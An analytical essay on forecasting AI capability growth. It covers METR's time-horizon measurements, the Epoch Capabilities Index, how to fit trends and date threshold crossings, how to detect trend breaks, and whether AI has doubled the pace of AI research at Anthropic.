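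| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Random errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | METR |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28–47% higher once they count | ErnestScribbler |
| A shared timing error as large as the usual difference between people | A factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler |

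Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time, and even that has a limited effect over a long range. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the human times for the longest tasks were twice as long as they should be relative to the shortest, the true number of doublings would be 12.3, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than the measured one.

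This reassurance is weaker for recent progress, which has taken place entirely among the longer tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham points out that most of these tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler names another bias, which can't be tested with the public data. If METR assigned its stronger workers to its harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and this could change the doubling time. A forecaster can therefore trust the long-run slope more than any one model's horizon, but predicting when models will cross a threshold requires both.

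### Whether ten times longer always means the same step

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data in October 2026. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for all the AI systems. They fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on the others. Its predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures.

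The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

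Few current forecasts depend on task lengths between two and 30 minutes, which the best models passed some time ago, and the old and new methods give almost the same success curves for the strongest AI systems. The finding matters more for task lengths that nobody has yet measured. Suppose one-month and three-month tasks were equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability would then raise a model's horizon from one month to three, and the chart would show a sudden leap caused by the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the straight line.

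Nguyen and Fithian also found support for METR's trend. Their method estimates an ability score for each AI system before converting it into minutes. When rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. This is probably because METR's fit uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on the model's overall position. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the number of minutes on its axis. The problem of unequal steps, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, affects human time between two and 30 minutes, and the ability scores have equal units only in the sense that the statistical model defines.

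### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does without human times. It combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The expected score of model m on benchmark k is

score = logistic(a_k × (C_m − D_k)),

where C_m is the ability of the model, D_k is the difficulty of the benchmark and a_k is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores.

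A model that has taken two tests puts both on the same scale, so no single test has to cover the whole period. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old test has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 50% on it, which puts its ability at 0. A later model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2, and 27% on a new, harder one. Since logistic(2 − 3) is 27%, the new test must have a difficulty of 3. The latest model has taken only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. It can now be compared with the early model, although the two never took the same test. The formula implies it would score 98% on the old test.

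The link between the two tests is the weak point. Only one model in the example took both, so the slope of the new test had to be assumed. If that slope were 0.5, the same scores would give the new test a difficulty of 4 and the latest model an ability of 6. A second model with results on both tests would help to estimate the slope. Training can also distort the link. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. If the linking model had been trained for the new test, that test would look easier than it is, and every later model placed on the scale using that test would get too low an ability estimate. The real index reduces both problems by using many tests and models, but it still needs some tests that the newest models have not saturated, because a model that gets nearly everything right on every test could have almost any ability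 above a certain level.

The makers of an index can choose its zero and unit freely, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten while dividing the slopes by ten. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean twice as much ability as a score of 80. A point has a definite meaning only in relation to a particular test, where it raises the log-odds of success by the test's slope. If the slope is 0.1 per point, gaining ten points raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

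The same relation turns a threshold on a test into a threshold on the index. The ability at which a model should score p is

C = D_k + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a_k.

On a test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a score of 80% corresponds to 174 points on the index. A forecaster could use the index this way for a dangerous skill if a test of that skill exists and scores on it rise with general ability.

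Capabilities in different subjects may not rise together closely enough for a single index to track them all. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores by subject. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it has 164 and Fable 5.1 has 167. A forecaster who used the overall index to decide whether Astra or Fable 5.1 was closer to a software threshold would wrongly pick Astra.

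Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two measures. The index can combine many benchmarks because it needs no external standard, but this also makes it harder to interpret. Most people can roughly picture a day's work by a programmer, but not a score of 166 points. Extending the time horizon, however, requires measuring how long people take to complete increasingly long tasks, which has become the harder part of METR's work.

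### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart, in which Kinniment and colleagues evaluate public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the January suite. On the new suite, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits both figures to the news site The Information. The January suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. Because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, the difference is weak evidence about whether progress has sped up.

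The longer tasks allow the new suite to measure longer time horizons, but most of its human times are estimates. If they are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from ten to 160. Independent errors tend to cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would remain. Going from a five-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes three doublings, or 10.8 months at the new rate. If the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours and the five-hour estimates are right, the horizon doubled only twice in that time, and the true doubling time was 5.4 months. METR could rule out such an error by paying people to do more of the week-long tasks, but this would be slow and expensive.

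Kinniment and colleagues also use METR's own index, the MCI. An index can in principle place models and tasks on a common scale without data on how long the tasks take humans, which is a clear advantage when so many of those times are guesses. But it would not show the length of the human projects that models could replace.

The results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

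METR cannot yet turn these grades into a trend line. The suite contains few such tasks, people have to grade the answers, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" cannot be expressed as a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. A developer whose threshold concerns AI that can choose its own research directions therefore has no measured trend to extend for that skill. The 3.6-month doubling time mainly describes tasks that a program can check.

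## Fitting the trend and dating the crossing

To date a crossing, a forecaster first keeps only the models that set a record when they came out, because the forecast is for when any model will first reach the threshold. In METR's January 2026 data, OpenAI's o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes. Claude Opus 4 came out a month later with 101 minutes, so the forecaster leaves it out.

The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the measure. Every doubling covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth looks straight. Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the line rises by s doublings a day, the doubling time is d = 1/s days. For a model with horizon h₀ released on date t₀, the crossing of a threshold H falls on

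T = t₀ + d × log₂(H / h₀),

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to go.

The forecaster can take h₀ from the latest model or from the fitted line's value at that model's date. If the model is above the line, the forecaster treats its lead as permanent by starting from the model, or as noise by starting from the line.

The last step is to carry the uncertainty through to the date. METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and recalculating the horizons each time. A forecaster who also refits the line in every round gets a range of crossing dates. A rougher method is to put the ends of the published intervals into the formula.

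### A 40-hour horizon, forecast in January 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The model was released on November 24, 2025. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Reaching it from 320 minutes would take log₂(2,400 / 320), or 2.9, doublings. METR gave three doubling times, depending on which models went into the fit.

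| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time to 40 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 570 days | June 17, 2027 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 381 days | December 10, 2026 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 259 days | August 10, 2026 |

The dates are ten months apart, although all three come from the same chart and the same starting point.

The starting point and the doubling time are both uncertain. At 131 days per doubling, the crossing would come in July 2026 if the true horizon were 729 minutes, and in April 2027 if it were 170 minutes. Varying only the doubling time, across its interval of 107 to 161 days, moves the date from October 2026 to March 2027. If the two errors were independent, the combined range would be late June 2026 to early May 2027. The real range is somewhat wider because the errors are linked. Overestimating the horizon of Opus 4.5 raises the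 starting point and steepens the line, and both make the estimated crossing earlier.

### What METR measured afterwards

The first check came within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times implied horizons of 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 hours by then, and METR measured about 12 hours. This result favoured fast growth, but all three predictions fell within the measurement's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

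METR could not have observed the crossing on the January suite, which had no task longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues got the first usable measurement in November, using longer tasks. According to Faisal, they found that GPT-6 Astra could finish about a working week of human work. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

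If Astra's horizon was 40 hours and no earlier model had reached it, the 89-day forecast was 24 days early, the 131-day forecast was 98 days late, and the 196-day forecast was 287 days late. Another public model may have crossed the threshold before Astra, but the 89-day forecast would still be the closest of the three.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because most of the human times behind the November result are estimates. If the 40-hour tasks actually take people 20 hours, Astra was one doubling short of the threshold in September. The crossing would then come in late December 2026 at the rate Faisal reports, one doubling every 3.6 months, and the 131-day forecast would be nearly exact.

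These crossing dates refer to public releases, but a developer planning its own safeguards needs the date on which the model exists inside the company, which is earlier than the release date on METR's chart. OpenAI, for example, was already warning about Astra's cyber abilities on August 7, almost four weeks before the public could use the model.

### Which years to include

A long window contains more models, so one odd measurement moves the line less. It also averages over several changes in method, which is useful if more are coming. But its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, predate the use of large-scale reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

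A trend fitted to a short window follows the current process more closely, but it relies on few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both fits. METR also published no uncertainty interval for the 89-day estimate, which performed best.

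There were signs of faster growth before January. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but noted that no very large jump had come. A forecaster could defend fitting the trend to any of the three periods.

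In January 2026, Cotra handled this ambiguity by adjusting the long-run trend's forecast upward. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, while Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Giving the three dates in the table equal weight would have implied a two-in-three chance of reaching 40 hours by then. It seems better to state the weight on each window than to pick one window. It also seems better to give recent windows more weight when there is a known reason for the change, as there was in January 2026, when developers had been expanding reinforcement learning.

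### Which curve to fit

METR compared three curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025: a straight line in minutes, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. That is a good reason to start with it, though a good fit to past models cannot show when growth might begin to speed up.

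There are two main arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth at some point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, observes that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, because it could complete tasks that take people any length of time. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, growth must become faster than exponential first. The paper also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten later doubling times.

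A simple way to model the steepening is to make each doubling take a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. The time for n doublings is then

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9), the horizon passes 40 hours in early November 2026, only five weeks before it would on the exponential curve. The two curves would therefore be hard to tell apart using data up to that horizon. The gap is much larger at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, which the steepening curve reaches in January 2028 and the exponential in December 2028. By June 2029 the steepening curve is infinite.

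A curve that is steep from the start is easier to test. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, included a superexponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. That August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR had measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, and another commenter called this strong evidence against the model. To reach four hours by December, the horizon would have had to double about every 45 days. The result counted heavily against that curve, but it did not rule out one that steepens later, when AI does more of the research.

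Growth could also slow down and level off. A logistic curve describes this, rising exponentially at first and then flattening towards a ceiling K. The difficulty is that the ceiling has almost no effect on the early data. On a logistic curve the growth rate is

g × (1 − h / K),

where g is the rate far below the ceiling. At Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours, a ceiling of 100 hours would have slowed growth by about 5%, turning a 131-day doubling time into 138 days. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would have slowed it by 0.05%. Both effects are tiny beside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, so the data cannot distinguish the two ceilings. METR declines to fit a logistic curve for this reason, and because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

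The choice still affects the date. A 100-hour ceiling would delay the 40-hour crossing from December 2026 to March 2027, and a ceiling below 40 hours would prevent it. Anyone who expects a ceiling therefore needs a reason outside the trend, such as a limit on chips, power or money.

Whichever curve the forecaster picks, a forecast of 40 hours also assumes that the relationship between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for an AI continues past the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian found this relationship to be uneven.

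### Calendar time or compute

Developers improve AI models using compute and research, so a trend plotted against calendar time holds only while those inputs keep growing as before. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon.

Their model begins with effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the horizon is a power law in effective compute, with exponent γ. Measuring growth as the yearly change in the logarithm,

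growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much compute with unchanged algorithms would multiply the horizon by 2.8.

The growth of A depends on experimental compute, E, which researchers use to try out ideas. Extra experiments speed up research, but ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. In the model these two effects soon balance, and A then grows at a fixed multiple of the growth of E. Call that multiple m. If C and E grow at the same rate,

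growth of horizon = γ × (1 + m) × growth of compute.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon therefore halves too, and the horizon takes twice as long to double. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

With γ = 0.454 and m = 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that they cite, fourfold growth in compute gives a doubling time of about 206 days, close to METR's long-run figure. Twofold growth would lengthen it to 413 days and, with Opus 4.5 as the starting point, delay the 40-hour crossing from July 2027 to March 2029.

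Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The 80% horizon lags behind the 50% one, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. The same applies to any more distant threshold.

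They tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how each run divided its compute between model size and data. This is decent support, though they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The points also level off slightly at the top. If returns to compute do diminish like this, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

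The weakest assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues found that accounting for human staff changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour is different because it can grow much faster than human staff. Their model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without more chips.

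If METR's new suite is about right, models reached the one-week horizon in 2026, earlier than the projection implied. Even its milder version delays this milestone by two years, which implies that it placed the milestone near or after the start of the slowdown in 2028. The early arrival does not refute the link with compute, since the slowdown has not begun, but it shows that a projection with a sound account of inputs can still give a poor date if it relies on an outdated growth rate.

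For a threshold a year or so away, extending the trend against calendar time seems better, because release dates are public and exact, while the compute figures required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily and at what price. For a threshold several years away, the forecaster has to ask whether developers can keep increasing their inputs, and can use a model like this one to turn the answer into a date.

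### How the errors grow with distance

A forecast date can be wrong because the starting level or the slope is wrong, or because the trend changes. The effect of each error changes differently as the threshold gets further away. The table extends the Opus 4.5 example to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), at 131 days per doubling. The last row shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. The 10% is invented, but ryan_greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply a slightly faster change.

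| | 40 hours | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings from Opus 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Central date | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Spread from the starting level (170 to 729 minutes) | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Spread from the slope (107 to 161 days) | 5 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Spread from a changing pace (10% less or more per doubling) | 2 months | 9 months | 29 months |

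An error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same number of months, however distant the threshold. If every horizon were too high by a factor of 2.3, the size of the shared timing error that ErnestScribbler considered, each date in the table would move about five months later. An error in the slope changes the length of every doubling, so its effect on the date grows in proportion to the number of doublings remaining. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* likewise notes that long-range forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling rate than to a constant factor in the horizons. In its example, the trend starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and reaches one month after roughly eight doublings of 218 days each, about 4.8 years after o1's release.

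Changes in the pace of doubling compound, because each doubling builds on the changes in all the earlier ones. The working-year threshold is about three times as many doublings away as the 40-hour threshold, but its spread in the last row is twelve times as wide. More measurements of past models would reduce the uncertainty in the starting level and the slope, but the next doublings might still not resemble the last ones.

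There is already evidence that the process has changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace at Anthropic to be double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate covers only one company.

METR's assessment nevertheless changed long-range forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%. After the assessment, all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

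The crossing date is similarly sensitive when the calculation restarts from Astra. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling the crossing falls in mid-April 2027. If its true horizon was 20 hours, the crossing moves to August. With the 40-hour horizon, the crossing would come in late December 2026 if progress were twice as fast from September onwards, and in late November 2027 if it were half as fast.

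## Telling a change of pace from noise

The date for a one-month horizon moved by eleven months depending on whether the pace of progress had doubled or halved since September 2026. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the newest models show a trend break, a lasting change in the slope of a trend, or just happen to lie above the old line.

### Fitting a line with a hinge

The usual test compares a straight line with a line that may bend once:

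y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T).

Here y is the measure, t is the date and T is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before T and changes by c each year after it, so the slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. If c is zero, there is no bend.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection when someone ran such a test on METR's time horizons. If the line bends just before the last point, it can even fit that point exactly.

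A fair test has to charge the bent line for its extra freedom. One common charge is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n,

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted quantities. The model with the lower BIC wins. The hinge adds two quantities, c and T. With 13 points they cost 2 × ln 13, or 5.1, so the bend has to remove at least 33% of the squared error to win. With 100 points it would have to remove only 9%.

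Choosing T after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a forecaster tries ten dates for the bend, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant when the trend is really straight. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. The forecaster can account for the search by simulating thousands of straight trends with realistic noise, picking the best bend in each, and counting how often it improves the fit by at least as much as the bend in the real data does.

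A slope measured over a short period is also more sensitive to errors in individual scores. If the newest model's score is off by 0.02, a slope drawn from the first point to the last changes by 0.027 a year over nine months, but by only 0.005 a year over four years. Models built on the same pretrained network also tend to share their errors, so a dozen points may hold less information than a dozen independent ones would.

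Predicting data left out of the fit is a tougher test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a possible bend and a hyperbola, to the early part of each of four measures. It scored their predictions for the next six months, added one more AI model to the fitted data, and repeated the process. On three measures (its own capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), a single straight line predicted clearly worse than the best curve, which used separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and models that do not. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that the pace changed but not precisely what the new pace is.

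The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A straight line predicted it best. This could mean the speed-up was limited to the kind of work developers train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks.

Even a real change of pace can be hard to date and measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on Epoch's own index, with growth 90% faster afterwards. On METR's time horizon, the change comes in October 2024, and growth is only 40% faster. If reasoning models caused both changes, the six-month gap and twofold difference in size give an idea of how far off a single estimate can be.

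A new training method may also lift every later model by a fixed amount without changing the trend's slope. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this happened when developers scaled up reinforcement learning until it rivalled pretraining. If so, the scale-up caused a one-time shift that brought the older trend forward by less than a year.

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the slope then doubles. Eight months later, models score ten points above the old trend line, the same as if they had made a one-time jump of ten points. If a threshold was 90 points away when the change happened, the jump brings the crossing forward by eight months, while the doubled slope brings it forward by three years.

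### The bend in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a hinge to the losses that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In the notation above, b is −0.022 a year, c is −0.134 and T is in February 2026, so loss has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. On the fitted line, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

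Other ways of fitting the trend make the new slope four to ten times the old one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary of METR's work. Even a fourfold change is large enough that random scatter seems an unlikely cause. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI's measurement changed or its models did.

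Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. Another concern is that OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for the switch.

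The tokenizer switch matters because loss is an average per token. If a model's total error on a passage is 91 and the passage has 100 tokens, its loss is 0.91. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens raises the loss to about 1.01, although the model predicts the text just as well. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress between 2023 and 2025 and made the old slope look too flat. It could not by itself explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after GPT-4o.

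In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep segment reflects delayed progress arriving all at once, helped by computing power that OpenAI had built up in the meantime. gw treats this explanation as the null hypothesis.

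The individual models fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI could evidently reach that loss a year before the bend by training a bigger model, so part of the bend reflects when OpenAI chose to train one again.

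If gw is right, neither slope is a good guide to the next few years. A forecaster might instead average over both the stall and the catch-up. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023, and if OpenAI reached 0.76 around November 2026, the average decline was about 0.04 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a year and a half, compared with five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

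Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, provide a partial check. METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's account of METR's view, part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. But the two companies used different test data, so METR warns against comparing the numbers directly.

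### Why the capability indices show no bend

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's MCI began rising faster in February 2026, though both might be expected to if pretraining started improving so much faster then. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how much they gain from producing many tokens, for instance by working through a problem at length. Loss measures only the first ability, while both indices also reward the second because they let models write as much as they need.

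On this explanation, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025 came mainly from better use of many tokens in reasoning, and its gains in 2026 came more from pretraining. A change of pace in one source can then fail to show in the total. In a hypothetical case, if reasoning added 13 points a year and pretraining added 2 in the first period, and reasoning added 5 and pretraining added 10 in the second, the index would rise by 15 points a year throughout.

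METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports, but the note's hypothesis can be tested. If the hypothesis is right, an index built from tests that limit every model to a very short answer should show a bend in early 2026. Until someone builds that index, the missing bend is a good reason not to apply the steep slope in loss to a threshold defined by capability.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

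Anthropic defines one capability threshold as a break in trend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

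METR's assessment of November 5 is the most detailed public test of the claim. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

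That interval covers only the noise in one analysis. When METR varied the choices behind that analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) distinguishes both ranges from METR's overall judgement of a rough doubling (1.3 to 3 times), which also draws on the interviews and confidential data.

An estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at 2. If the 95% interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true figure is above 2 is nearly 40%. The baseline matters just as much, because if AI help had already made the earlier period 10% faster, 1.9 times that pace would be 2.1 times the pace without AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

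The same closeness affected what Anthropic told the public. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

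The redacted evidence includes important intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, but these data would best show whether AI caused the change. Readers therefore cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, a figure METR itself calls substantially uncertain. METR also says that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

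### Other readings of the same points

Mowshowitz concedes that the AECI data for released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, with no change in slope. The unreleased models are evidence against that reading, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart using only the largest class of model at each time. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put Mythos to use, makes the ratio 1.69. In these versions the recent slope is 27 to 29 points a year, about the same as METR's 29. The disagreement is mainly about how fast Anthropic was improving before, so it matters more for a threshold defined as a ratio than for next year's score.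 dprkay also allows that the whole pattern may be noise, because the error bars are very large.

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of tests could also contribute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own), while the top of Epoch's index depends more on mathematics.

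In a reply to METR's report, added later to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation. The leading score on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, and AI coding help had little to do with its speed-up.

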